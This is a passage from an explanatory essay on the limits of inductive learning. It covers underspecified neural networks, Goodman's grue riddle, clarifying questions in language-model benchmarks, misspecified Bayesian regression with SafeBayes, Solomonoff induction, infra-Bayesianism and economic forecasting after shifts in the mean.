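A larger test set of ordinary pictures would not help much. It would measure the 75.9% more precisely but would still lack the cases on which the networks differ most. It might eventually show that one copy scores 76.0% and another 75.9%, but this would be a reason to prefer the first copy on pixelated pictures only if accuracy on ordinary and pixelated pictures rose together. The two often do rise together across very different models, and BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row of the table. But D'Amour and Heller found that among copies with nearly equal scores, a good result on one test may be of little use in predicting results on the others.

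### Medical models

The same group repeated the experiment with medical models. For models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the seed affected performance more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. For models that identify skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied. Scores for a small group of patients vary more than scores for everyone, so the fair comparison is with random groups of the same size.

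A third set of models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as the time of day and which tests the staff ordered. Both kinds help to predict the injury in the hospital that supplied the data, the operational ones because staff order different tests for patients who worry them. A model that relies on ordering habits may fail when those habits change. D'Amour and colleagues altered the time stamps and laboratory entries in the records and retested the models. Depending on the time of day, the spread between models was 1.14 to 1.22 on the ordinary test and 1.64 to 1.96 on the altered records. The spread grew by about half, far less than for pixelated pictures, so this experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the seed affects how much a model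 relies on operational signals. The seed did not make some models good and others useless.

Such ties can arise in genetic risk scores because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. In one population, either of two variants may predict a disease equally well, even if only one contributes to it. A score that uses the other loses accuracy in a population where the two occur together less often. D'Amour and Heller report that underspecification affected how well such scores worked in other groups of patients.

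### Measuring how much the data leave open

Damien Teney, Maxime Peyrard and Ehsan Abbasnejad give the exact definition of their volume measure in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Let H be the hypothesis space and H′ the largest set of hypotheses in it that meets three conditions. Every member has a low error on the training data, every member has a low error on the held-out data, and any two members give different predictions on almost all inputs from outside the training distribution. The degree of underspecification is then

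vol(H′)/vol(H)

where vol is the volume that a set of hypotheses occupies in the space of possible weights.

The third condition is too strict if taken literally. The definition covers problems with two possible labels, and three hypotheses can't all disagree with one another about the same input when there are only two labels, so H′ could contain at most two distinct prediction rules. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a looser criterion and count how many models they can train that fit the data while relying on different features.

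Volume is also a poor measure of how much a tie matters. In the epidemic example, the pairs of β and D that fit the early cases form a narrow band around the curve β = 0.20 + 1/D. More precise early counts make the band thinner, so its share of the space falls towards zero. But the band stays the same length, and the predicted peak still ranges from 15% to 48% of the population. That range is more useful than the volume to someone planning hospital beds.

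### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A natural objection to Goodman's riddle is that green is simpler than grue. Learners often prefer simple hypotheses, and a Bayesian learner can build this preference into its prior, for instance by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If "grue" takes 20 more bits to describe than "green", the prior odds are about a million to one in favour of green. The emeralds seen before t leave these odds unchanged, so the learner confidently predicts that emeralds first seen after t will be green. Everyone who applies this rule in the same way gets the same answer.

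However, the rule depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to objects that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. In that language, green has the longer description and the 20 bits count against it. Even universal priors, which weight every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, depend on the choice of programming language.

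The best reply is that greenness is easier to detect. A device can recognise green light without knowing the date, whereas a grue detector would need a clock. This is a good reason to prefer green, but it relies on knowledge of light and instruments, which we cannot get from observing emeralds. A sceptic could also construct grue-like rivals to that knowledge. People rightly ignore such rivals, because otherwise they could not predict anything, but this adds an assumption to the data.

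Many ties in machine learning are harder to break by simplicity than Goodman's. For example, an infectious period of 5 days is no simpler than one of 20. Teney and colleagues point out that recognising birds on a city street requires using shape instead of background texture, but that colour or texture may matter more for recognising traffic signs or analysing medical images. A general preference for one kind of feature would therefore suit only some tasks.

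D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network trained to use the smallest weights, measured by overall size, that fit its data. Small weights are a common mathematical definition of simplicity. The resulting predictors did well on ordinary test data but could still fail badly when the inputs shifted in certain directions. Preferring small weights picks out a single solution, but that still leaves open whether this solution behaves as users need.

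### Separating data and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to collect data for which the tied hypotheses make different predictions. One emerald found after t would be enough for Goodman's case, and photographs of birds in streets would help show whether a model relies on the bird or the background. Medical researchers already test models on patients or equipment from elsewhere, a practice they call external validation. If such a test reveals a problem, developers can add similar cases to the training data, for example by pixelating some pictures.

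This only works for differences that someone has thought to look for. Training on pixelated pictures does not guarantee good results at low contrast, and a hospital can't test its model on images from a camera that doesn't exist yet. Relevant data may also be expensive or unethical to collect. A hospital would have to order tests at random, even for patients who urgently need them, to separate illness completely from ordering habits. D'Amour and Heller recommend repeated stress testing because a system's requirements and conditions of use change.

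Broader training can help without targeting a particular difference. BiT, which was first trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on corrupted pictures than ResNet-50, but it is also a larger model, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain. BiT models with equal test scores still differed from one another, and at low contrast their scores varied more between seeds than ResNet-50's did.

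When no data are available to distinguish the hypotheses, a developer can still train several models and look for disagreement. With an ensemble of the three epidemic models, a health service would see that the peak could be anywhere from 15% to 48%. Reporting only their average, 31%, would hide that range. Averaging also does not remove shared errors, so if nine networks out of ten classify birds by their backgrounds, the average will mostly do the same.

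Changing the seed may also produce too little variety, so Teney and colleagues train their models to differ. For each picture, they calculate how small changes in the pixels would alter each model's output, and penalise two models if the same changes affect both. Models can satisfy this penalty by reacting differently to meaningless patterns of pixels while agreeing on every natural picture, so a second penalty limits the models to using variations that occur in natural images. The researchers learn these variations from unlabelled pictures, ideally similar to those the model will be used on.

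In an experiment on answering questions about pictures, this method produced three models that gave identical answers to most training and held-out questions but relied on different visual clues. Teney and colleagues can also combine selected features from several models into one. The ensemble shows alternatives that fit the original data, but choosing among them requires test data from the new setting, expert knowledge or a rule suited to the task.

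### Asking for the missing information

A chatbot can sometimes get that information from its user. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, distinguish two ways in which a request can be underspecified. The model may not know which task the user has in mind, or it may know the task but lack a necessary detail. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, may need to name a country. In the first case, the probability of an answer y to a conversation x is an average over the possible tasks t:

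P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

Suppose a request could mean either of two equally likely tasks, and the model knows the correct answer to each. If the answers differ, the model still incurs a loss of 1 bit when it predicts which one the user wants. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that developers can't train this uncertainty away, because it comes from what the user left out. That is true of any particular request, although more training could teach a model which meaning users usually intend. A model that knows that most English-speaking users who ask about the film live in the United States or Britain has fewer likely answers to consider, but it may still give a user in Japan the wrong date.

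Kirchhof and colleagues note that users may lose interest if a chatbot asks too many questions, and that they may not know the missing detail. Instead of asking, the chatbot can cover every possibility in a long answer or fill the gap with an unstated assumption. An unstated assumption is especially risky because the answer looks complete.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether language models could identify the right question to ask. They removed one necessary fact from logic, planning and arithmetic problems, and gave the model a list of possible questions. Some of the planning problems were complete, and for these the correct choice was to ask nothing. In one of the simplest examples, Janet ate one of her eggs and the problem is to find how many she has left, so the correct question is how many she had at the start. Li and colleagues distinguish a missing fact from ambiguity,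 in which a request has several readings, each with an answer.

The tests ran between June 2024 and March 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the prompt contained no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Arithmetic in equations | Arithmetic in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
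| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |

The arithmetic problems were much smaller, averaging 3.5 variables against 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Although the logic and planning problems were harder, a mechanical search up to ten steps deep still found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

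Li and colleagues then checked whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing fact and kept only the cases in which a model solved at least one completed version. Gemini's score on planning rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it still chose wrongly in almost half of the cases it could solve with full information. The logic scores barely changed, but this comparison is less informative because the completed problems had true-or-false answers, which a model can guess, and the filter removed none of the 1,150 problems for Gemini or GPT-4o. The planning result is better evidence that solving a problem and noticing that information is missing are partly separate abilities. Even when "not sure" was an option in the planning problems, the models tended not to choose it.

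## Bayesian regression with a wrong noise assumption: no hypothesis is true

If one of the three epidemic models had the correct infectious period, following patients to see how long they stay infectious would break the tie between them. If none did, a Bayesian learner would still reweight all three, and with enough data it would usually become certain of one.

### Becoming certain of a false hypothesis

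Suppose the learner that considers only the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin receives a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Heads outnumber tails by about 20 in every 100 tosses, so after 100 tosses the odds for the 0.7 coin are about (7/3)^20, or 23 million to one. The learner is practically certain of a false hypothesis. Its expected log loss is 1.004 bits per toss, slightly more than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring the data and always assigning heads a probability of 1/2. Further tosses do not lower this loss.

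Berk described this behaviour in general terms in 1966. As Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, summarises the result and its later extensions, the posterior concentrates, under regularity conditions, on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence. The reason is simple when the list of hypotheses is finite and the observations are independent. The posterior odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are

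prior odds × 2^(total log loss of B − total log loss of A)

Over many observations, the difference in loss per observation converges to KL(truth‖B) − KL(truth‖A), so the odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.033 bits for the 0.7 coin and 0.277 bits for the 0.3 coin.

If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior need not settle. With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk. After 10,000 tosses the lead is typically about 100 in either direction, which gives odds of more than 10^36 to one. But the lead also returns to zero about 80 times on average during those tosses, and each time the odds are even again. The learner therefore spends most of its time nearly certain of one coin or the other, and occasionally switches from one to the other.

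Misspecification also slows learning when one hypothesis is clearly closer to the truth. After 50 tosses of the 0.6 coin, the learner still favours the 0.3 coin about 6% of the time. If the tosses came from the 0.7 coin, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. A bad hypothesis is more likely to be ahead when the best available one is wrong, and a large space has many bad hypotheses that can get ahead.

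A learner can converge on the right answer and still overestimate how precise its estimate is. For example, a learner might estimate an average from measurements with variance 4, using a model that fixes the variance at 1. Its estimate approaches the true average, but the posterior is only half as wide as it should be, so an interval that should contain the true average 95% of the time contains it only 67% of the time. With more measurements the interval narrows, but it still contains the true average only 67% of the time.

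### An experiment with noise at half the points

Linear regression models an outcome as a weighted sum of input features plus random noise. The standard version assumes the noise has the same variance for every input, which is often false. For example, spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones. Statisticians usually regard this as a minor flaw, because the weights, called coefficients, can still be right.

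Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that a wrong noise assumption can seriously harm a Bayesian learner. The longer first version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), describes the main experiment in full. The learner considered 51 models, the simplest with no features, the next with the first feature, and so on up to 50 features. It put a prior on the models, giving more weight to the simpler ones, and on the coefficients and noise variance within each model.

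Grünwald and van Ommen generated each data point by first tossing a fair coin. After tails, they drew all the features at random from a normal distribution and set the outcome to

Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise with variance 1/20

When the coin lands heads, they set every feature and the outcome to zero. These points look harmless because they lie exactly on the true regression line. There are no outliers, the usual explanation when a regression goes wrong.

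The hypothesis space does not contain the truth, because each hypothesis has a single noise variance for all inputs. The hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence gives the four relevant features their true coefficients and sets the noise variance to 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. Its mean squared error is still the lowest any predictor can achieve, 1/40, or 0.025.

Over the first 100 data points, the squared error of ordinary Bayesian prediction averaged about three times as much, roughly 0.075. A learner that ignored the features and always predicted zero would have an error of 0.045. The posterior put most of its weight on models with many irrelevant features, and the Bayesian learner underestimated its own errors.

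In a control experiment, the noise had variance 1/40 at every point, as the models assumed. Ordinary Bayesian prediction then did very well, and raising the maximum number of features from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. With the uneven noise, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with a maximum of 100 features than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited features it would probably never recover, though they have not proved this. Such a failure would not contradict the theorems descended from Berk's, because in large spaces they require stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct. One of the weakest known sets of conditions fails for this regression with unlimited features.

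### How bad hypotheses can predict well together

For a single hypothesis with noise variance σ², the expected log loss, in natural logarithms, is

mean squared error/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For a given σ², the hypothesis with the lowest log loss therefore also has the lowest squared error. A Bayesian mixture's total log loss is also at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of any hypothesis in it with prior weight w, because the mixture gives every dataset at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. With continuous coefficients, this bound grows slowly with the amount of data. These two facts seem to guarantee a low squared error.

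They do not, because the formula applies to single hypotheses, and a mixture can make predictions that none of its members makes. Suppose a coin is fair and the hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The 0.6 hypothesis is the best of the three and loses an average of 1.029 bits per toss. The other two each lose an average of 1.737 bits, but an equal mixture of them gives heads a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit.

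In the regression, a mixture of hypotheses can imitate noise that varies from point to point, even though no single hypothesis in the space can be narrow in one place and wide in another. When a model has many features and little data, many different settings of its coefficients fit all the points so far closely, so the posterior allows a very small noise variance. If every feature of a new point is zero, the coefficients have no effect and all the settings make nearly the same prediction, so the mixture is narrow and correct. At any other point the settings disagree, which makes the mixture wide.

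The table illustrates the effect with invented but realistic numbers. Every member of the mixture has noise variance 0.005. Away from zero, their predictions have a variance of 0.145 around their average, and that average is far enough from the truth to raise the squared error there from 0.05 to 0.15. Log losses are in bits, and they can be negative because the loss for a continuous outcome uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.

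| Predictor | Log loss at zero | Log loss elsewhere | Average log loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single hypothesis | −1.34 | 0.11 | −0.61 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of complicated hypotheses | −2.50 | 0.68 | −0.91 | 0.075 |
| One member of that mixture, drawn at random | −2.50 | 40.1 | 18.8 | 0.148 |

Compared with the best hypothesis, the mixture gains 1.16 bits on each point at zero and loses 0.57 bits on each of the others. Its log loss is therefore lower overall, even though its squared error is three times as large and its members predict very poorly on their own.

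This also explains why the posterior moves towards complicated models. A model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave the data, and each model predicts with a mixture over its own coefficients. A modest amount of data fixes the coefficients of a model with four features, so its predictions soon have nearly the same width everywhere. With the same data, the plausible coefficients of a model with 50 features still give different predictions, so the width of the mixture can vary. This lowers the model's total log loss and so raises its posterior weight. Once there are many more data points than features, the large model's coefficients settle too and the advantage disappears, which is why the learner took longer to recover with 100 features than with 50.

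Grünwald and van Ommen call this phenomenon hypercompression, because a lower log loss means that one can store the data in fewer bits. In the loss identity for the coins, it appears as a negative learning gap. If the model and prior were right, the chance of the mixture beating the true hypothesis by a total of K natural-log units would be at most e^(−K). In one run of the experiment, the mixture was more than 30 units ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 points, which would then have a probability below one in ten trillion. A learner normally discovers misspecification by predicting worse than it expected to, but here the evidence was that it predicted too well.

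### Giving the evidence less weight

The proposed repair changes one symbol in Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The likelihood is the probability a hypothesis assigns to the data, and η is the evidence weight. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses η = 1, while a learner with η = 0 keeps its prior whatever data it sees. With η = 0.5, two heads would change the two-coin learner's beliefs as much as one head does now.

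The earlier interval example shows why setting η below 1 can help. The measurements had variance 4 but the model assumed 1, so the learner treated each one as four times as informative as it was. Setting η = 1/4 gives the posterior the correct width. In a regression with a fixed noise variance, setting η = 0.4 has the same effect on the coefficients as multiplying that variance by 2.5. The learner fits small deviations less closely, and its prior keeps the irrelevant coefficients closer to zero.

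One might object that a posterior with an exponent is no longer a probability that anything is true. But nor is an ordinary posterior when the learner knows that all its hypotheses are false. Jewson reviews an interpretation by Bissiri and colleagues that covers both cases. The posterior is the set of weights that minimises

η × (average total log loss of the hypotheses under the weights) + KL(weights‖prior)

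The first term is small when the weights favour hypotheses that fit the data, and the second is small when the weights stay near the prior. Balancing the two is reasonable even if no hypothesis is true. The value of η sets the relative importance of fit and closeness to the prior, and there is no special reason to set it to 1 when the model is wrong.

To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order. At every new point, it computes the posterior from the earlier points and records the average log loss, on that point, of a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total. The usual Bayesian approach would choose the η whose mixture has the lowest log loss, but this fails here because the bad mixture has an excellent log loss. In the table above,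 the mixture of complicated hypotheses has a log loss of −0.91 bits, but scoring single hypotheses drawn from it gives 18.8 bits, because this removes the benefit of averaging the predictions of hypotheses that disagree.

In the experiment with uneven noise, SafeBayes usually chose η close to 0.4 and avoided the large errors. It needed about twice as many points as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. Adding another 50 irrelevant features hardly affected it. Several standard methods for choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation (repeatedly testing on data left out of the fit), also had severe problems with these data.

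SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian prediction in the control experiment. Some loss is unavoidable, because a learner with a correct model that sets η to 0.4 needs two and a half times as much data to reach the same odds. SafeBayes also takes considerable computation, since 100 data points require 2,500 posteriors. The chosen η depends on the order of the data even when the order means nothing, as Grünwald and van Ommen mention in the paper's supplementary material. Grünwald proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis, but his proof requires a condition that this regression does not satisfy.

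A smaller η also cannot make up for a prior that gives too little weight to hypotheses near the best one, and it may harm a learner whose goal is low log loss, because ordinary Bayesian prediction was already doing well by that measure. Jewson notes that one number cannot in general correct the width of the intervals for every coefficient. Changing η also does not change which hypothesis is nearest in KL divergence, and that hypothesis may be a poor choice. Under a normal noise model, a single point ten standard deviations from its prediction adds 72 bits to the log loss, so a few such outliers can determine which hypothesis is nearest. Some statisticians therefore replace log loss with a loss that penalises outliers less. They must then choose η again, because the new loss has no natural scale.

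It is unclear how often real data cause this much trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they designed their example to be nasty, and the effect was weaker when the points at zero had a little noise. They also cite later work by de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary Bayesian prediction on several real datasets. Anyone who plotted the artificial data would have seen that half the points were at zero and chosen another model. A sceptic could conclude that the learner needed a larger hypothesis space and that the exponent reduces the problem without fixing its cause.

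### Including every computable hypothesis

The sceptic is right about this regression, because adding hypotheses in which the noise varies with the inputs would put the truth inside the space. But someone would have to notice the problem first. Adding every mixture of the existing hypotheses would protect against hypercompression in general, since no mixture could then beat the best member. In the regression, this would mean allowing the noise to follow any combination of any number of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

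Ray Solomonoff proposed a far larger hypothesis space in 1964. His learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, and most other prediction problems can be encoded as such sequences. In the simplest version, its hypotheses are all the probability distributions over sequences that a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many programs, but one can list them, so each can have a positive weight and the weights can sum to one. Solomonoff gave more weight to shorter programs, as in the halving rule that favoured green over grue.

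The bound on a mixture's loss implies that if a 20-bit program generates the data, this learner's total log loss is at most about 20 bits more than the program's, however long the sequence. On the alternating sequence from the two-coin example, such a program would have zero loss, so the mixture would lose at most about 20 bits in total. The two-coin learner loses more than that in its first 18 tosses and never improves. The same bound holds against every computable predictor on every sequence, even one that no program could generate. This is the basis of the claim that Solomonoff's prior is universal.

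Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that no universal prior exists in the sense that matters. The first part of the argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so a universal learner ought to learn it. Yet the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every outcome. For the two-coin learner, this procedure produces the alternating sequence if ties go to heads.

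Solomonoff's mixture, which can match every computable predictor, is therefore not computable itself, because otherwise it would fail on its own sequence. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to get closer to a computable mixture by also admitting programs that may stop producing output. A computer can approximate the resulting mixture's probabilities from below, with estimates that never get worse. Predicting the next bit requires dividing one such probability by another, however, and Sterkenburg shows that the ratio cannot be approximated this way. A computer can approach it in the limit, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Stopping the calculation to make a prediction gives a computable predictor again, with its own sequence that it can never learn.

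Sterkenburg's other objection concerns the choice of programming language, which also affected the comparison of green and grue. If a 1,000-bit program can translate one language into another, total losses under the two priors differ by at most about 1,000 bits. That difference is negligible over a billion observations, but with only 500 yes-or-no observations, the choice of language can determine the predictions. Sterkenburg adds that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture under some choice of language. Advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor unless someone first argues for a particular language, and that argument requires the kind of assumption about the world that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

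Defenders treat the mixture as an ideal, and these objections don't refute the mathematical results. Sterkenburg replies that little advice follows from the ideal beyond including as many hypotheses as possible. For every learner that anyone can build, there is also a computable sequence it cannot learn to predict, so enlarging the hypothesis space can reduce misspecification but not eliminate it. How much this matters depends on whether a real environment would ever resemble the one that generates Putnam's sequence, which runs the predictor and then does what the predictor considers unlikely.

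### Learners inside the world they predict

Such an environment is realistic, because real learners are part of the world they predict. A trader's forecasts move prices, and rivals who can guess the forecasts will trade against them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, centres on this situation. They contrast the usual theoretical agent, which stands outside its environment and can be larger than it, with an embedded agent, which is part of the environment and made of the same materials.

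An embedded agent cannot hold a complete picture of its world. If it has n bits of memory, it can distinguish at most 2^n situations, but a world that contains those n bits and one more independent bit has at least 2^(n+1). A complete picture would also have to include the agent and the picture itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that one cannot assume realizability for such an agent, and that learning theories that depend on that assumption do not apply.

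A possible reply is that a hypothesis need not be a complete picture. The laws of a very large world could be short enough to write down, and a program can contain a copy of its own text without infinite regress. This shows that the true description might fit in the agent's memory. But a Bayesian learner also has to calculate what each hypothesis predicts, and an agent that simulated its whole world in detail would have to simulate itself doing so, faster than it actually runs. If it then acted on a prediction of its own behaviour, it could falsify the prediction by doing the opposite. In practice an embedded agent has to use coarser hypotheses that leave things out, and these are at best approximately true. (A learner that leaves things out can also find that a fixed world seems to keep changing.)

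### Guarantees relative to the best hypothesis

One response is to stop asking for the truth and to compare the learner only with the best hypothesis it has. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study this comparison when the data come from some distribution in a set broader than the hypothesis space. They measure the learner's regret, which is its expected extra log loss:

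regret = KL(truth‖learner) − KL(truth‖best hypothesis)

They then look for the learner with the smallest worst-case regret over all the truths in the broader set. The main result is that this regret is approximately what it would be if the truth were in the hypothesis space. The difficulty of learning therefore depends mainly on how rich the learner's own hypotheses are, and only slightly on how broad the set of possible truths is. In one version of the problem, the learner can predict only with mixtures of its own hypotheses, as ordinary Bayesian learners do.

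This approach does not guarantee that the best hypothesis predicts well. In the loss identity, regret is the learning gap and excludes the misfit. After every pair of tosses in the alternating sequence, the two-coin learner's total loss equals that of each coin, so its regret is zero, but it still predicts worse than someone who always says 1/2. The regret guarantee is also specific to log loss. In the uneven-noise experiment, ordinary Bayesian prediction had negative regret in log loss on the same stretch of data where its squared error was three times the best possible.

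### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can make a claim about some part of the environment and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, which contains every distribution consistent with the claim. (The full theory uses somewhat more general objects, which also record what the agent would have received had events gone differently, so that its plans stay consistent as it learns.)

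For example, suppose every odd-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, and the even-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the learner to represent. Every ordinary hypothesis in its space is false, because each is wrong about the even bits. But the hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 1" is true, because the set of distributions it stands for contains the real one.

A set of distributions doesn't supply a single expected value for an action, so the agent evaluates each plan by the worst expected result over the set and chooses the plan for which this is highest. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning 1 if the bit is 1 and losing 1 if it is 0. It should bet on the odd bits and decline the even ones, because in the worst case all the even bits are 0. This guarantees an average gain of 1/2 per bit, whatever produces the even bits. A Bayesian learner that also bets on the even bits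 has no such guarantee. If a rival who can predict its bets controls those bits, it may lose on them everything it gains on the others. (Economists use related worst-case rules to choose policies when they distrust their models.)

The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious. If the even bits turn out to be 1 nine times out of ten, betting on them would gain an average of 0.8 per bet, but the agent forgoes this unless another of its hypotheses implies that ones are common there. It also no longer has a single probability for every event, which makes it harder to say how surprised it should be or to score its forecasts with log loss. Infra-Bayesianism still requires a true hypothesis, since its guarantees apply only when at least one of the agent's partial descriptions is correct. But a true description of part of the world is much easier to include in a hypothesis space than a true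 description of all of it.

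## Economic forecasts after a shift in the mean: the truth changes

A description can fit everything a learner has observed and become false tomorrow. David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that no reasoning can rule this out. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, which assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume had written in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that we "suppose, but are never able to prove" the resemblance. We can't prove it by logic, because a world where trees flourish in December and decay in June involves no contradiction, or from experience, because every argument from past experience to the future already relies on it.

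If nothing in nature stayed constant, no learner could predict anything. Nonstationarity is more limited, because one feature of the process changes while others stay the same. *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) gives the example of the average age at death, which has risen from about 40 to about 80. A forecaster who assumed a constant level would have failed badly. But since about 1860 the average in rich countries has risen at a nearly constant rate of about two days per week, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed, so a forecaster who assumed a constant rate of change would have done well.

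### Three sources of surprise

Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons why an outcome may be unpredictable. Intrinsic unpredictability is variation within a known distribution that the available information does nothing to reduce, as in roulette. Instance unpredictability comes from a distribution with fat tails, which produces an extreme outcome now and then. Forecasters may know how often to expect one, but not when it will come or how large it will be. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts at a time nobody anticipated. The most damaging case for forecasters is usually a location shift, which is a change in the mean. (A tax rise that the government announces a year ahead also changes the distribution, but forecasters can allow for it.)

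Roulette and fat tails are both examples of stochasticity, because a learner that knew the true distribution would still face them. In practice, fat tails also involve underspecification, because extreme outcomes are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. Extrinsic unpredictability is nonstationarity.

A single extreme outcome could come from a fat tail or a shift, but the outcomes after it help to distinguish the two. Any distribution with finite variance gives a probability of at most 1/100 to outcomes ten or more standard deviations from the mean, so two independent draws that extreme in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After a large shift in the mean, however, successive outcomes this far from the old mean are to be expected. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) uses this to explain why investment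 managers in the financial crisis complained of several successive events many standard deviations from the past average. The events were ordinary under the new distribution. The argument works best when the extremes all have the same sign, because a run of large gains and losses could also come from a rise in the variance.

The same event can also belong to different categories depending on what one measures. If a share price falls by a fifth in a day and stays at the new level, the daily return has one outlier, but the price has a location shift.

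### Theorems that need a constant distribution

Suppose a series returns halfway to its mean in each period:

next value = mean + 0.5 × (last value − mean) + noise

The noise has variance 1, the mean has been 10 for a long time, and a forecaster knows all of this exactly. The best forecast is then 5 + 0.5 × last value, which is right on average and has a mean squared error of 1. If the mean drops to 4 without warning, the average next value becomes 2 + 0.5 × last value.

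According to a standard theorem, the conditional expectation, which is the average outcome given what the forecaster knows, is right on average and has the lowest possible mean squared error. The usual proof that it is right on average is to write the outcome as its conditional expectation plus a forecast error v and take the conditional expectation of both sides, which shows that v averages zero. Hendry and Mizon point out that this proof uses the same distribution to form the forecast and to average the outcomes. If the last value before the drop is 10, the old distribution gives a forecast of 10, but outcomes under the new one average 7. The error therefore averages −3 under the distribution that generates the outcome, even though it averages zero under the old one.

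By a related theorem, missing information makes forecasts less accurate but does not bias them. This holds in the example as long as the mean does not shift. A forecaster who ignored the last value and always predicted 10 would still be right on average, with a mean squared error of 1.33, which is 0.33 higher than if they had used it. Not knowing about the drop adds 9, the square of 3, to the mean squared error of a forecaster who does use the last value.

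Under the law of iterated expectations, today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast. Economists use the law to simplify plans that cover many periods, for instance when the value of a share depends on what next year's buyers will expect of the year after. Suppose the series stands at 10 just before the drop. Today's forecast of its value two periods ahead is 10. A forecaster who has learned of the drop by tomorrow will predict 2 + 0.5 × tomorrow's value. Tomorrow's value averages 10 under today's distribution, so tomorrow's forecast averages 7 under that distribution. The true average two periods ahead is 5.5. The three numbers would be equal if the mean had stayed at 10.

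Hendry concludes that shifts invalidate the mathematics of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the behaviour of an economy from the forward-looking plans of households and firms. He compares the theorems behind these models to Euclid's result that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, which does not hold for a triangle drawn on a globe.

One could defend the models by saying that a rational forecaster would have allowed for the drop, but the forecaster would need to know its chance and size. If the mean has a 5% chance of dropping to 4 in the next period, the conditional expectation at a last value of 10 is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85. This forecast is right on average over many possible histories, and the law of iterated expectations holds again. Hendry and Mizon think it highly unlikely that anyone could write down a distribution of all future breaks once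 and for all, though they accept that people can foresee some. The defence therefore seems good for breaks that recur often enough to have a known frequency, but weak for those without precedent.

### Forecasting rules that recover

After the drop, the old model predicts 5 + 0.5 × last value when the average outcome is 2 + 0.5 × last value, so its forecasts are too high by 3 on average in every later period. Even when the series has settled at 4, the model predicts a rise to 7 each time. Re-estimating the mean from all the data corrects the error only slowly. With 100 values from before the drop and ten from after it, the average is still about 9.5.

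Hendry argues that most economic forecasting systems share this fault because they assume that the economy returns to a fixed equilibrium. One example is COMPASS, which the Bank of England adopted after its earlier model broke down in the financial crisis. In a later exercise covering the recession, COMPASS forecast that output would rise while it was falling sharply. A simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values, made the same error for the United States.

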